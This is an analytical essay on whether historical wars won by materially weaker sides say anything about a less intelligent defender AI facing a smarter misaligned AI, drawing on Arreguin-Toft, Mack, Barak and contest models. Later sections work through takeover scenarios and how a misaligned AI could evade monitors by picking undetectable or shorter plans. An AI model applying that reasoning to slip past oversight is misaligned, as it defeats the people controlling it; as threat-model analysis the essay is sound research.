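# Do wars won by the materially weaker side tell us anything about contests between AIs of unequal intelligence?

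## The question and what it would take to answer it

An asymmetric conflict is a war between sides of very unequal strength. The side with more people, soldiers and money usually wins, but there are many exceptions, including the United States' loss to North Vietnam and the Soviet Union's loss to the Afghan mujahideen. Arreguin-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* reports that the weaker side had won 28.5 percent of asymmetric conflicts since 1800.

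People now cite that record in a debate about the danger of a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and the public would reject. Such an AI might also be a superintelligence, much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Humans would probably have AIs of their own to help them. The hard case is when the AI on the human side (the defender AI) is less intelligent than the misaligned one. If small armies have held out against empires, perhaps a less intelligent defender could hold out against a more intelligent attacker.

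A side is materially inferior if it has fewer resources than its opponent, such as people, weapons, computers or money. It is cognitively inferior if it is worse than its opponent at finding, judging and carrying out plans, whatever resources each side has. The war literature is about material inferiority. Arreguin-Toft's "strong actor" is the side with far more material power, which he computes by multiplying population by armed forces, and the "weak actor" is its opponent. These labels don't indicate which side was cognitively inferior.

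### The inference

Written out, the argument from war runs like this:

1. Weak actors sometimes win wars against strong actors.
2. So a side can be inferior to its opponent and still survive.
3. A defender AI that is less intelligent than a misaligned AI is inferior to it.
4. So a less intelligent defender AI might survive a more intelligent attacker.

The meaning of "inferior" changes between steps 2 and 3. Step 1 supports step 2 only if "inferior" means materially inferior, because the war data covers only material inferiority. Step 3 is about cognitive inferiority. Light boxers sometimes beat heavy ones, but that isn't evidence of how often a blindfolded boxer beats one who can see.

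Even though step 4 says only that a less intelligent side "might" survive, the argument needs the further premise that whatever lets poor armies beat rich ones would also let less intelligent defenders beat more intelligent attackers. Survival is logically possible whatever happened in past wars. Without the further premise, those wars give us no reason to think it more likely than it would otherwise seem.

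Adam Elkus makes a related argument in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). His example is Vladimir Putin's plan for the invasion of Ukraine. Putin drew it up in near isolation, informants and officers reported what they thought he wanted to hear, and the plan failed. Elkus uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for the way faulty information, broken machines and other people wreck plans that look good on paper. He argues that a brilliant AI would also meet friction if it had to work through humans, though he grants that this does not decisively refute the catastrophe scenarios.

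Some of that surely carries over, since trucks break down no matter who planned the convoy. But the people who misled Putin were about as intelligent as he was, so his failure is evidence about how hard it is to manage one's intellectual equals. The invasion doesn't test whether they could have misled a planner far better than any human at spotting lies.

Part of the disagreement is over what "intelligence" means. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, uses the word for any traits that go into making effective decisions, so more intelligence almost automatically means more power. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects that such a definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. The objection has force against anyone who infers intelligence from success, since "the smarter side wins" then becomes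 true by definition. If cognitive inferiority is defined as being worse at planning, and resources are counted separately, the question stays open, because a good planner with too few resources can still lose.

### Which side is the strong actor?

A misaligned AI could be smarter than the defender AI and still be much poorer. Such a poor attacker might have escaped from its developer and be running on stolen computing power, while the defender has data centres, money, and the help of governments and companies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise based on a roughly similar situation, in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The scenario was called "Robot Insurgency", which puts the AI in the role that guerrillas have in the war data. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*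 (2025), Boaz Barak also considers a world in which the defenders have more resources. He expects the present order to last as long as they keep that advantage, on the simplifying assumption that intelligence can be measured in units of computing power.

When a misaligned AI has fewer material resources than the defender, the defender is the strong actor and the AI is in the position of the guerrillas. Every guerrilla victory in the record, including Vietnam, is therefore a reason for concern rather than reassurance. The strong actor won 71.5 percent of the wars, and the weak actor won the other 28.5 percent. If the record applied at all, 28.5 percent would be a low estimate of the AI's chance of winning against similar material odds, because the guerrillas had no great intellectual advantage over the armies they fought and the AI would have one.

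The other possibility is an attacker that is both smarter and better supplied than the defender. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, argues that even human-level AI could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in total population and resources. Against a better-supplied attacker, the defender is the weak actor, and wars won by the weaker side are evidence in its favour. But it also has a disadvantage in intelligence far greater than any the weak actors in the data faced, so 28.5 percent would be a high estimate of its chances.

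A weaker side can survive a richer attacker without defeating it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) works through a series of cases, each worse for humanity than the one before. In the first, humans can impose credible sanctions on the AI. In the next, the AI is too powerful to punish but must compete with rivals for what humans produce. Then it has no rivals, and in the last case it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future. The paper argues that misalignment and a vast gap in strength do not by themselves guarantee catastrophe. In these cases, people could be saved by the AI's own interest rather than by their skill at resisting, and wars of resistance are poor evidence about that interest.

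A poor attacker may also become rich. An AI that is better at making money or breaking into computers will not stay poor if nobody stops it. Arreguin-Toft left out the few wars in which the ratio of forces moved dramatically towards equality during the fighting. That was reasonable because he wanted to explain how the weak win while still weak, but it excludes the wars that most resemble an AI gathering resources during a contest.

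### What transfer requires

Using findings from one kind of contest as evidence about another is what "transfer" means here. It needs two things.

For these wars to tell us anything about contests between AIs, the same mechanism has to be at work in both. Arreguin-Toft explains upsets by arguing that the interaction of the two sides' strategies matters more than their initial power. A weak actor can win by fighting in a way that the strong actor's methods do not suit. But the weak side must find that way of fighting, recognise that it will work and hold to it while the enemy adapts, and a less intelligent side is less able to do these things. On this account, the materially weak win partly because they are not cognitively weak. Other proposed explanations depend less on intelligence. For instance, a strong actor may give up because the prize is not worth the burden of occupation, and a less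 intelligent defender could in principle benefit from that as much as a more intelligent one.

The other requirement is data in which the relevant quantity varied. A drug trial that gives every patient the same dose cannot show what doubling the dose would do, however many patients it enrols. Human wars have the same defect with respect to intelligence. Commanders and training differed, but both sides in every war were human. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a similar gap in political theory. It argues that theories of legitimate government assume rulers and ruled have roughly equal cognitive abilities, and that scholars have not examined this assumption because it has always held.

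One way to respect this limit is to study AI whose abilities are close to ours. Goldstein (2025) applies a standard model of war, in which fighting breaks out when bargaining fails, to a possible war between humans and AI. He focuses on AI with broadly human capabilities, so the two sides' minds are at least roughly comparable, as in the wars the model was built for, whereas a much more intelligent opponent would be outside that range.

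### A worked example

A small model makes the gap in the data visible. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of anybody's chances. Let R be the ratio of the defender's resources to the attacker's, and C the ratio of the defender's intelligence to the attacker's. The odds of winning are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Suppose that

ln(odds that the defender wins) = a·ln(R) + b·ln(C)

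where a and b set how much resources and intelligence matter. When the sides are equal in both respects, the right-hand side is zero and the fight is 50:50.

The resource half of this comes from economics, where a "contest success function" is a rule that turns two sides' efforts into a chance of victory. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) discusses a version in which the odds equal the resource ratio raised to the power a. He adds that each side could have an effectiveness coefficient, in case one side's resources do more per unit, but omits it for simplicity. The dispute about AI is over what belongs where he left the coefficient out.

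The war data yield a rough value for a. If a side outmatched 10 to 1 wins 28.5 percent of the time, its odds of winning are 0.285/0.715, whose logarithm is about −0.92. The logarithm of 1/10 is about −2.30. Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives a ≈ 0.40. This estimate is crude because 10 to 1 is the minimum ratio for inclusion in the data, and many of the wars were more lopsided. A 10 to 1 advantage is also less extreme than it sounds, because power is population times troops, so a side with a little over three times as many of each already qualifies.

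No such calculation is possible for b. In human wars C is about 1, the logarithm of 1 is zero, and b·ln(C) vanishes whatever b may be. The data fit b = 0.4 exactly as well as b = 4. Now take a defender half as intelligent as its attacker, so that C = 1/2:

| Value of b | Defender wins, with 10 times the attacker's resources | Defender wins, with a tenth of the attacker's resources | Resource advantage the defender needs for an even fight |
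|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.5% | 28.5% | none |
| 0.4 | 66% | 23% | 2 to 1 |
| 1.33 | 50% | 14% | 10 to 1 |
| 4 | 14% | 2% | about 1,000 to 1 |

The well-supplied defender is likely to win in the second row and very unlikely to in the last, and no war in the record is evidence for one row over the other. Evidence about b has to come from contests in which skill or intelligence did differ, such as wars between armies of very unequal competence or games between strong and weak computer programs.

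The last column is an exchange rate, the extra material resources needed to make up for a given shortfall in intelligence. It's possible that no amount would be enough. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives the example of playing chess against the former world champion Magnus Carlsen after he has given up a rook. An extra rook is a huge advantage between equals, but it isn't enough for an ordinary player to beat Carlsen.

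The formula also assumes that the effects of resources and intelligence add, so a tenfold resource advantage helps the defender equally whether its opponent is slightly or vastly smarter. This assumption could be wrong in either direction. A smart enough attacker might take over the defender's computers, and the defender's extra resources would then help the attacker. Or, against some defences, intelligence beyond a certain point might give the attacker no further advantage.

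The shape of the curve is also a choice. Hirshleifer prefers a formula in which success depends on the *difference* between the two sides' efforts. He thinks it suits conflicts with sanctuaries, imperfect information and victors who get tired or distracted. In one of his examples, one side commits about 66 units of effort and the other commits none, yet the idle side keeps 6.7 percent of the prize. Under the ratio formula it would keep nothing. So two respectable formulas disagree about what happens when one side is hopelessly outmatched, which is the case that matters most for AI. More generally, the political scientists King and Zeng (2006) proved in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that the farther a "what if" question lies from the available data, the more its answer depends on the choice of model.

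### Faster, more numerous or better minds

So far, C has stood for "intelligence" as though it were one quantity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates three ways a mind could exceed ours, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

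Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, one person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. Numbers help most when the task can be split into pieces, but the workers then have to communicate, which takes time.

This distinction matters a good deal for whether the war data apply to AIs. An AI that can copy itself onto more computers gains numbers much as a country does by raising troops, so an advantage in numbers belongs mostly under R, where the war data have some bearing. Speed falls between R and C. It gives one side more thinking per day, as extra staff would, but it also lets that side act several times before the other can answer, which extra staff would not. Quality belongs under C. The worked example is weakest here, because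 "half as good at thinking" has no plain meaning, unlike "half as fast" or "half as many". The guide also says that it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor.

Warnings about AI often combine material advantages with advantages in intelligence. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027, with 50 million people who are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. A military historian could say something useful about a hostile country of 50 million, but the history of war contains no country in which everyone had such abilities, and adding more ordinary wars to the record would not supply one.

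## Two centuries of wars between unequal armies

Arreguin-Toft published his theory as a journal article in 2001 and as a book in 2005. Most of his data come from Correlates of War, a catalogue of armed conflicts. He counted a conflict as a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths a year on average.

He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war, then halved the strong actor's total because great powers have other commitments. He included a war if the strong actor was still at least five times as powerful, or ten times before the halving. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. The ratio was about 50 to 1 after the halving.

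These totals measure what a country could have used, and strong actors often used very little of their total. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, notes that American troops in Vietnam never reached 0.25% of the American population. At around 500,000, they were about twice as numerous as North Vietnam's army in 1965. North Vietnam never faced odds close to 50 to 1 on the ground. A misaligned AI that committed everything it had would be a much harder opponent than a great power that had the same advantage but used little of it.

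The book covers 200 wars between 1800 and 2003. The overall split of 71.5 to 28.5 percent hides a large change over time:

| Period | Wars | Won by the weak actor |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

In the article, Arreguin-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong actor, so the Korean War of 1950–53 counts as one. This is reasonable if the weak side only wants to survive, but most people would expect a stricter definition of winning from a book called *How the Weak Win Wars*.

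The breakdown by period leaves out the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq because the book appeared too early in the period after 2000. The Afghan war ended in August 2021, when the United States left "in defeat", according to *Are We at War?*. A Swedish defence professor writes in an article for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences that the trend appears to have continued since 1998, but gives no new count.

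### Direct and indirect strategies

Arreguin-Toft divides strategies into direct ones, which target the enemy's armed forces to destroy its capacity to fight, and indirect ones, which target its will to fight.

He assumes that the strong actor is the attacker. It can attack directly or resort to what he calls barbarism, which means systematically breaking the laws of war, above all by harming civilians. He counts much strategic bombing as barbarism. The weak actor can defend itself directly, army against army, or wage guerrilla war, in which small forces avoid pitched battles and wear the enemy down.

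If both sides choose direct strategies, or both choose indirect ones, nothing offsets the strong side's advantage in power and it should win quickly. If the approaches differ, the war should last longer. An army built for big battles can't find guerrillas who avoid battle, and bombing a country that uses a direct defense tends to strengthen its population's will to resist. Delay hurts the strong side because everyone expected it to win fast. Its leaders have to escalate or look incompetent, and either way the pressure to withdraw builds. In the article, wars averaged 2.7 years when the approaches matched and 4.9 years when they differed.

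The results in the book fit this pattern, as Arreguin-Toft reports them:

| Approaches of the two sides | Wars | Won by the strong actor | Won by the weak actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 151 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| Opposite | 22 | 36.4% | 63.6% |

The rows add up to 173 wars instead of 200 because many civil and colonial wars left no record of the strategies.

The second row is the most important to the theory, and it records 14 victories in 22 wars. The difference between the rows is too large to put down to chance, but the 63.6 percent is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 43 to 80 percent.

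The first row is stranger because the weak side won 35 wars (23.2 percent of 151) in which power should have decided the outcome, compared with 14 in which strategy was supposed to make up for its weakness. The article's appendix lists Indochina (1945–54), Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan, probably the most famous guerrilla victories of the twentieth century, among the same-approach wars that the strong actor failed to win.

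Part of this comes from how Arreguin-Toft coded the wars. If the two sides changed strategies one after the other during a war, he used the last pairing, so a war that began with an army chasing guerrillas and ended in barbarism counts as "same approach". Vietnam may be miscoded, because the appendix and a footnote in the article put it in opposite categories. Moving it would change both percentages by less than two points.

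Other wars in that group had little to do with guerrillas. Japan beat Russia in 1904–05 and Israel beat a much larger coalition in 1967, both by fighting the enemy directly. Better training and planning are the obvious explanations, since the measure of power leaves them out. If so, these wars show how well a materially weaker side can do when it is *more* skilful than its opponent. A less intelligent defender AI is assumed not to have that advantage.

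### Which side tires first

Mack had offered a simpler explanation a generation earlier. The war was total for Algerian or Vietnamese rebels because a foreign army was occupying their country, but limited for France or the United States because the rebels couldn't invade them. A government can't put a limited war ahead of everything else it does. The war competes with welfare spending, people resent the taxes and conscription, and soldiers begin to wonder why they should die for it. Opposition at home grows as the war goes on.

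So the insurgents don't have to win on the battlefield. Only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but losing them destroyed the French government's political ability to continue the war. In the Battle of Algiers the French army broke the rebels' organisation, but France still left Algeria within a few years. Mack thinks the structure of such conflicts wears down the stronger side's political ability to fight, whether or not its generals make mistakes.

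He also discusses cases in which the strong side did not tire. The Soviet Union quickly crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, where it thought its own security was at stake. White settlers in Africa were another exception. They stood to lose their whole position, while a government in Paris or London could give up a colony and carry on, so he expected the settlers to be more formidable than the far more powerful countries they came from.

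Arreguin-Toft raises three objections to this account:

- Powerful states often care a great deal about small wars. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics because it believed that the sea route to India, and with it the empire, depended on the Cape.
- Political exhaustion takes time, and nothing in the theory explains why some of these wars end quickly while others drag on.
- If a given gap in power always produced the same gap in resolve, the weak should have won about as often in 1850 as in 1950.

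The objection about Britain defeats the claim that we can infer a country's resolve from its power, but it doesn't refute the idea that whichever side cares less will give up first. The point about time is closer to an amendment, because Mack assumed that the insurgents had found a way to avoid losing and asked how they then won. The two theories fit together quite well, because a mismatch of strategies makes the war long and a long war exhausts the side with less at stake. The objection about the trend would be the strongest of the three if Arreguin-Toft could explain the trend himself.

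### Why the weak began to win more often

He attributes this to imitation. After 1945 the great powers built mechanised armies for a war in Europe, while rebels from Algeria to Cuba copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla methods. The share of wars with mismatched strategies therefore rose from 5.9 percent in 1800–49 to 22.2 percent in 1950–98.

That increase is too small to explain why weak actors began winning more often. The share of mismatched wars rose by 16 percentage points, and the weak side's success rate was about 40 points higher in those wars, so its overall success rate should have risen by less than 7 points, but it rose by 39. Adrien Schu, who reviewed the book in French, noticed that even in same-approach wars, weak actors' success rate rose from 7 percent in 1800–49 to 32 percent in 1950–2003. He also asks why only weak actors should learn from other people's wars, when strong ones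 could do the same.

*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) argues that mechanisation made armies worse at defeating insurgents. In its data on 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, great powers defeated the insurgents in 81 percent of the cases before the First World War and in 40 percent of those after it. The older armies lived off the land, often brutally, and their constant dealings with villagers taught them to tell insurgents from everyone else. An army with tanks and trucks brings its own supplies and lives on large bases, so it has trouble making that distinction, and when it punishes the wrong people it drives them into the insurgency. In the data, more mechanised armies were more likely to lose.

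Lyall and Wilson also criticise Arreguin-Toft for mixing guerrilla wars with conventional ones and urban revolts, and they consider his 10 to 1 threshold arbitrary. His tables can't separate the effect of strategy from that of terrain, type of government or the exact balance of power. Certain kinds of country may choose certain strategies, and the strategies themselves may make little difference.

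Arreguin-Toft had already answered some of this criticism in 2001. He conceded that even perfect data of this kind would show only a correlation, so he added a case study. He also checked whether foreign support explained the result, and found that weak actors without it were still three times as likely to win when the two sides' approaches differed as when they matched. The article has no comparable check for terrain or for how lopsided each war was, so that part of the criticism still applies.

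Other scholars emphasize politics. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argues that nineteenth-century colonial powers had stronger political will, local collaborators, a tolerant international climate and the freedom to pick their battles. Deriglazova (2014), in *Great Powers, Small Wars*, concludes that economics and politics shaped the wars since 1945 more than military capacity and strategy did.

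We would need better data to choose between these explanations for why weak actors' success rate more than quadrupled within 150 years. But they involve things like supply trucks and public opinion, and none requires weak actors to have become cleverer relative to strong ones. Someone who knew only the record up to 1849 would have badly misjudged weak actors' chances in wars after 1950, even though both sides were still human. The 28.5 percent is an average over very different circumstances, and there is no reason to expect it to hold when one side is an AI.

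### Vietnam

Arreguin-Toft treats the American war in Vietnam as the strongest case for Mack's theory and tries to explain the war better than Mack did. He divides the war into four contests that overlapped in time.

The first was the bombing of the North from 1965 to 1968, which failed to make Hanoi stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Meanwhile American troops fought pitched battles against regular North Vietnamese and Viet Cong units and won them overwhelmingly. They did badly against guerrillas, because they relied on artillery and air strikes that killed villagers and turned the survivors against them. Finally, the Americans began hunting down the Viet Cong's leaders in the Phoenix programme. Arreguin-Toft classes this as a mild form of barbarism and judges it the most successful thing the Americans tried.

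By his account, the United States had defeated the North militarily by 1969. Hanoi withdrew some of its troops, cut back the fighting and waited, confident that American opinion would eventually force President Nixon to leave Vietnam, which he did in 1973.

Schu thinks this concession refutes the theory. If the side that lost the military contest still won the war, he argues, then each side's willingness to continue decided the outcome. He says much the same about Afghanistan, where the Soviet army turned to barbarism, inflicted serious losses on the guerrillas and went home without winning. Arreguin-Toft accepts that Afghanistan is a counterexample but not that it refutes his theory.

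I think Schu's reading is the more natural one for the end of both wars.

The opposing strategies help explain why the fighting lasted so long, but both great powers left because they no longer wanted to pay for it.

### How the weak held out

These accounts describe seven things that helped weak actors survive. For a less intelligent defender, it matters whether each one requires the weak side to understand and predict its opponent, and whether it works only against an opponent that political pressure can wear down.

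| What helped the weak side | Must it predict its opponent? | Must the opponent be open to political exhaustion? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctuary | Very little | Usually, since hiding drives nobody out |
| A supportive population | Somewhat, to keep its secrets | Usually |
| Delay | Somewhat | Yes, or at least sensitive to cost |
| The opponent's limited stakes | No | Yes, or at least sensitive to cost |
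| The opponent's restraint | Yes, if its plans rely on it | No, but it must have scruples or fear a scandal |
| Outside help | Very little | No |
| Choice of counter-strategy | Yes | Not necessarily |

Only outside help requires neither. A highly intelligent AI with few resources could also use everything in the table, and it would presumably be better than the Viet Cong at the parts that take foresight.

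Sanctuary is the advantage that requires the least thought from the weaker side. The Murids, Muslim tribes of the Caucasus, held out against the Russian empire from 1830 to 1859, partly because the Russians couldn't get their heavy guns through the beech forests of Chechnya. The forests would have stopped the guns however intelligent the defenders were. Eventually the Russians cut the forest down, and Arreguin-Toft reports that resistance soon collapsed. A more intelligent attacker might have thought of this much sooner. Terrain may also matter less than people suppose, since Lyall and Wilson found no evidence that rough country helps insurgents win.

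A friendly population feeds, warns and hides guerrillas, but it can hide them only while the army can't tell a guerrilla from a farmer. The Phoenix program in Vietnam did so much damage because the Americans had good intelligence about whom to target. An attacker that was far better at telling guerrillas from civilians could remove most of this protection without any extra soldiers.

Delay works if the opponent has better uses for its resources, even without elections or a free press. Portugal was a dictatorship when it fought its African wars, and Mack describes how its elite argued over whether the colonies were worth the expense. An AI might have no factions to set against each other, but it would still have other uses for its resources, and it might abandon a fight that took more of them than winning was worth. This is the most plausible way for the lesson of these wars to apply to AI.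 Delay fails if the AI is growing stronger in the meantime, or if it thinks its survival is at stake, as it might if humans were trying to shut it down.

Relying on an opponent's restraint is riskier, as the Boers discovered in the South African War. After the British took their first capital in March 1900, the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. According to Arreguin-Toft, faith in British civility persuaded them to fight a guerrilla war, which would leave their farms and families in enemy hands. The British put the families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost. They had misjudged an enemy no more intelligent than they were. Predicting what a much more intelligent AI will refrain from doing is harder, especially if the AI has reason to mislead the defender.

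Outside help can rescue a side that doesn't know how to beat its enemy. When Indonesian nationalists were fighting the Dutch, the United States threatened to cut off Marshall Plan aid to the Netherlands unless it settled with them. Mack calls this threat the critical factor. Lyall and Wilson also find that states lose more often when insurgents have foreign support. A country fighting a misaligned AI could get help from other countries. If all of humanity were on one side, the only outsiders left would be other AIs, and they would have to be strong enough to affect the outcome and hard for the misaligned AI to win over.

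Choosing the right counter-strategy takes the most understanding. North Vietnam's leaders studied their lost battles and concluded that American firepower would nearly always destroy their main units. They told their troops to fight at such close range that the Americans couldn't safely use artillery or aircraft, and they moved resources into the guerrilla war. Weaker thinkers can sometimes borrow such ideas, as many rebels borrowed Mao's. But Mao's methods had already worked against the kind of army those rebels faced, and nobody has a tested method for use against a superintelligence.

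### What counted as winning

In most of the famous cases, the weaker side won when the stronger side withdrew. Mack stresses that the insurgents had no way of defeating France or the United States militarily, and both countries kept their armies and territory after losing. A misaligned AI that wanted the same land and electricity as humans would have nowhere to withdraw to, so its position would be closer to that of the French settlers in Algeria than to that of the government in Paris.

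The strong actor also usually wanted something from the people it was fighting, such as obedience or a change of policy. Patricia Sullivan's 2008 study, summarised on the Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* page, found that when major powers intervened for aims they could achieve by brute force, they succeeded 75 percent of the time and took 15 months on average. When they needed the other side to comply, they succeeded less than half the time and took 36 months. An AI that needed human workers would also depend on compliance, while one that only wanted to seize computers or power stations would have aims it could pursue by brute force.

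Strong actors seldom set out to exterminate their opponents. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, concluded in 1967 that pushing North Vietnam to its breaking point would have meant virtual genocide. North Vietnam's endurance depended partly on its enemy's unwillingness to go that far. Arreguin-Toft writes that guerrilla war can bring a people more harm than they can bear when the attacker aims to destroy them.

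The most one-sided wars are the most likely to be missing from the data. Lyall and Wilson included an insurgency only if each side suffered at least 100 casualties, which excludes slaughters in which the stronger side suffered few. They found 105 cases from before 1900 and say this is surely an undercount, especially if states wiped out some insurgents along with the societies they came from.

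## North Korea and the claim that intelligence can be counted like other resources

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak makes an optimistic argument that relies on the side with far more resources keeping a dangerous enemy in check. His argument doesn't require weak armies to beat strong ones, which happens less often.

Barak's example is North Korea. He says Kim Jong Un is probably one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. Kim has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Barak thinks that with its present technology, North Korea might well have ruled the world 200 years ago. Today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in GDP per person.

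From there he reasons roughly as follows:

1. The damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, and not on its absolute power.
2. To a first approximation, we can measure intelligence in units of compute (computing power).
3. The world stays orderly because people spend more on defence, policing and safety than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks.
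4. Intelligence makes each unit of resources go further, but it does this for defenders as well as attackers.
5. So if aligned AIs have much more intelligence in total than misaligned ones, the present order can continue.

Barak grants that a superintelligence with no rivals could destroy humanity if it wanted to. He also grants that intelligence may help attackers more than defenders, in which case defenders would need a bigger lead than they need now. But he denies that there is a level of intelligence that is fatal to humanity regardless of what else exists in the world.

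The argument depends mainly on step 2. If intelligence is an amount that adds up across systems, many mediocre AIs can have more of it than one brilliant AI. The defenders as a group are then no longer the less intelligent side, and their cognitive disadvantage has become a material advantage. Barak said explicitly in replies to comments on the post that he means the total intelligence each side controls, and that he doesn't think of superintelligences as individual units.

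### What the North Korean example compares

Nobody thinks Kim Jong Un is much smarter than the governments that contain him, so present-day North Korea is another case of a side with fewer resources but similar intelligence, like the weaker sides in the war data.

If today's North Korea were moved back 200 years, its roughly 26 million people would be in a world of about 1.1 billion, outnumbered about 40 to 1. Barak thinks it might win anyway. Some of its advantage would be material, because it would bring its bombs. But it would also know two centuries more physics, chemistry and military history than anyone else, and could carry out plans that its enemies couldn't understand or counter. An AI that was far better than its rivals at science might be in a similar position. This part of the example, in which the outnumbered side might win, is therefore the part that looks most like a gap in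 intelligence.

Barak said in the comments that the defenders would have to dominate the misaligned AIs completely, as the United States dominates North Korea, and that a balance like the one between the American and Russian nuclear arsenals wouldn't be enough. The American economy is on the order of a thousand times larger than North Korea's. But Arreguin-Toft's measure, population times troops, gives a ratio of only about 13, because North Korea has roughly as many soldiers as the United States. It isn't obvious which of these ratios, if either, applies to compute.

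Containment has also had a mixed record in Korea. Much richer countries tried for decades to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons and failed, but they have since deterred Kim from using them. Deterrence works because he wants to stay alive and in power and knows he would lose both if he used them. Deterring a misaligned AI would require knowing what it wants and being able to take it away.

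### Intelligence as compute

Measuring intelligence in compute is reasonable if both sides have equally good software. A unit of compute then produces the same amount of thinking for either side, and the side with more chips can run more copies of its AI or let each copy think for longer. This would be a good description of a fight against a stolen or malfunctioning copy of a model the defenders also have, but such a copy would not be a more intelligent opponent.

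A misaligned AI with better software could be ahead despite having far fewer chips. Suppose it controls 1 percent of the world's compute but gets 200 times as much thinking out of each chip. It then does about twice as much thinking as everyone else combined. The defenders could count every chip in every data centre and believe they were ahead 99 to 1, because the count wouldn't reflect an unknown improvement in software.

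We could correct for this by multiplying each side's compute by its efficiency. But we would still be assuming that quantity makes up for quality in equal proportion, so that twice as many minds compensate for minds half as good. This means setting b equal to a in the formula of the opening section. We couldn't test that assumption with the war data, but we might be able to with evidence about how minds combine.

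### When many weaker minds equal one better mind

Whether intelligence can be counted like other resources depends on the task. If a defender has to check a million computers for a known sign of intrusion, twice as many workers can check twice as many computers in the same time, and a genius would do the job little better than anyone else. Barak's assumption is almost exactly true for work like this.

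Searching for a solution is different. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the attempts are independent, and anyone can recognise a success. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, 29 independent attempts give a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. At 1 percent, it takes 299 attempts, and at one in ten thousand, it takes about 30,000. Large numbers can therefore make up for much lower intelligence, unless the chance per attempt is zero. But copies of the same AI are far from independent, because they share blind spots, and a trick that fools one of them may well fool them all.

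It is often hard to tell which attempt succeeded, so the group might take a vote. Under Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, the majority of a large enough group is almost always right if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently. With 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time, which is much worse than relying on a single voter. This is a problem for a defender whose opponent is good at deception, because a good deception fools most people.

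Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues measured both effects in a 2024 paper, *Large Language Monkeys*. They gave an AI model up to 250 attempts to fix each of a set of real software bugs, and used the software's own tests to check whether any attempt worked. The model fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. That beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which used stronger models and fixed 43 percent.

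The results were less encouraging on mathematics problems with no automatic test to pick out the right answer. After 10,000 attempts, models had produced at least one correct answer to more than 95 percent of the problems. But choosing an answer by majority vote, or with a second model that scored the answers, stopped getting better after a few hundred attempts. Although the models in the study are long obsolete, producing a good answer is still different from recognising one.

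In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move and had advice from several strong young players. They did much better than a typical voter would have done alone, but Kasparov still won. Another 50,000 voters of the same standard probably wouldn't have changed the result.

In both examples the problems were fixed in advance or came from the rules of a game, but a misaligned AI would choose the problems the defenders face. If it understood the defenders well, it would look for a plan they had almost no chance of spotting, where p is close to zero and extra copies add least. A defender's average score over many tasks is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on the task its enemy picks.

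Numbers help the defenders most in surveillance. Barak points out that someone trying to get dangerous help from an AI needs to get past its refusals only once, but if the developer is watching for suspicious requests, he has to avoid notice every time. The same goes for an AI that needs many steps to carry out a plan. If the defenders have a 1 percent chance of catching each step, they will catch a 300-step plan about 95 percent of the time.

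A more intelligent attacker could reduce that 1 percent. If it fell to one in ten thousand per step, the defenders would catch the same plan only 3 percent of the time. They could get back to 95 percent by having about 100 monitors check each step, so a definite amount of compute can make up for the loss in quality if the monitors make independent mistakes. But the attacker could also look for a plan with fewer steps. Barak wants developers to reserve a fixed and fairly high share of compute for safety research, monitoring and mitigation, and says that monitoring may need more compute than the work itself. That is a sensible policy if his way of counting is even roughly right.

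### How much more defence than offence?

The offence–defence ratio is the number of units of defensive effort needed to cancel one unit of attacking effort. At a ratio of 1, defenders with a little over half the world's compute would be safe. At a ratio of 100, they would need 99 percent. If each unit of the attacker's compute also did ten times as much thinking as a unit of the defenders' compute, the defenders would need 99.9 percent, because the intelligence gap multiplies the ratio.

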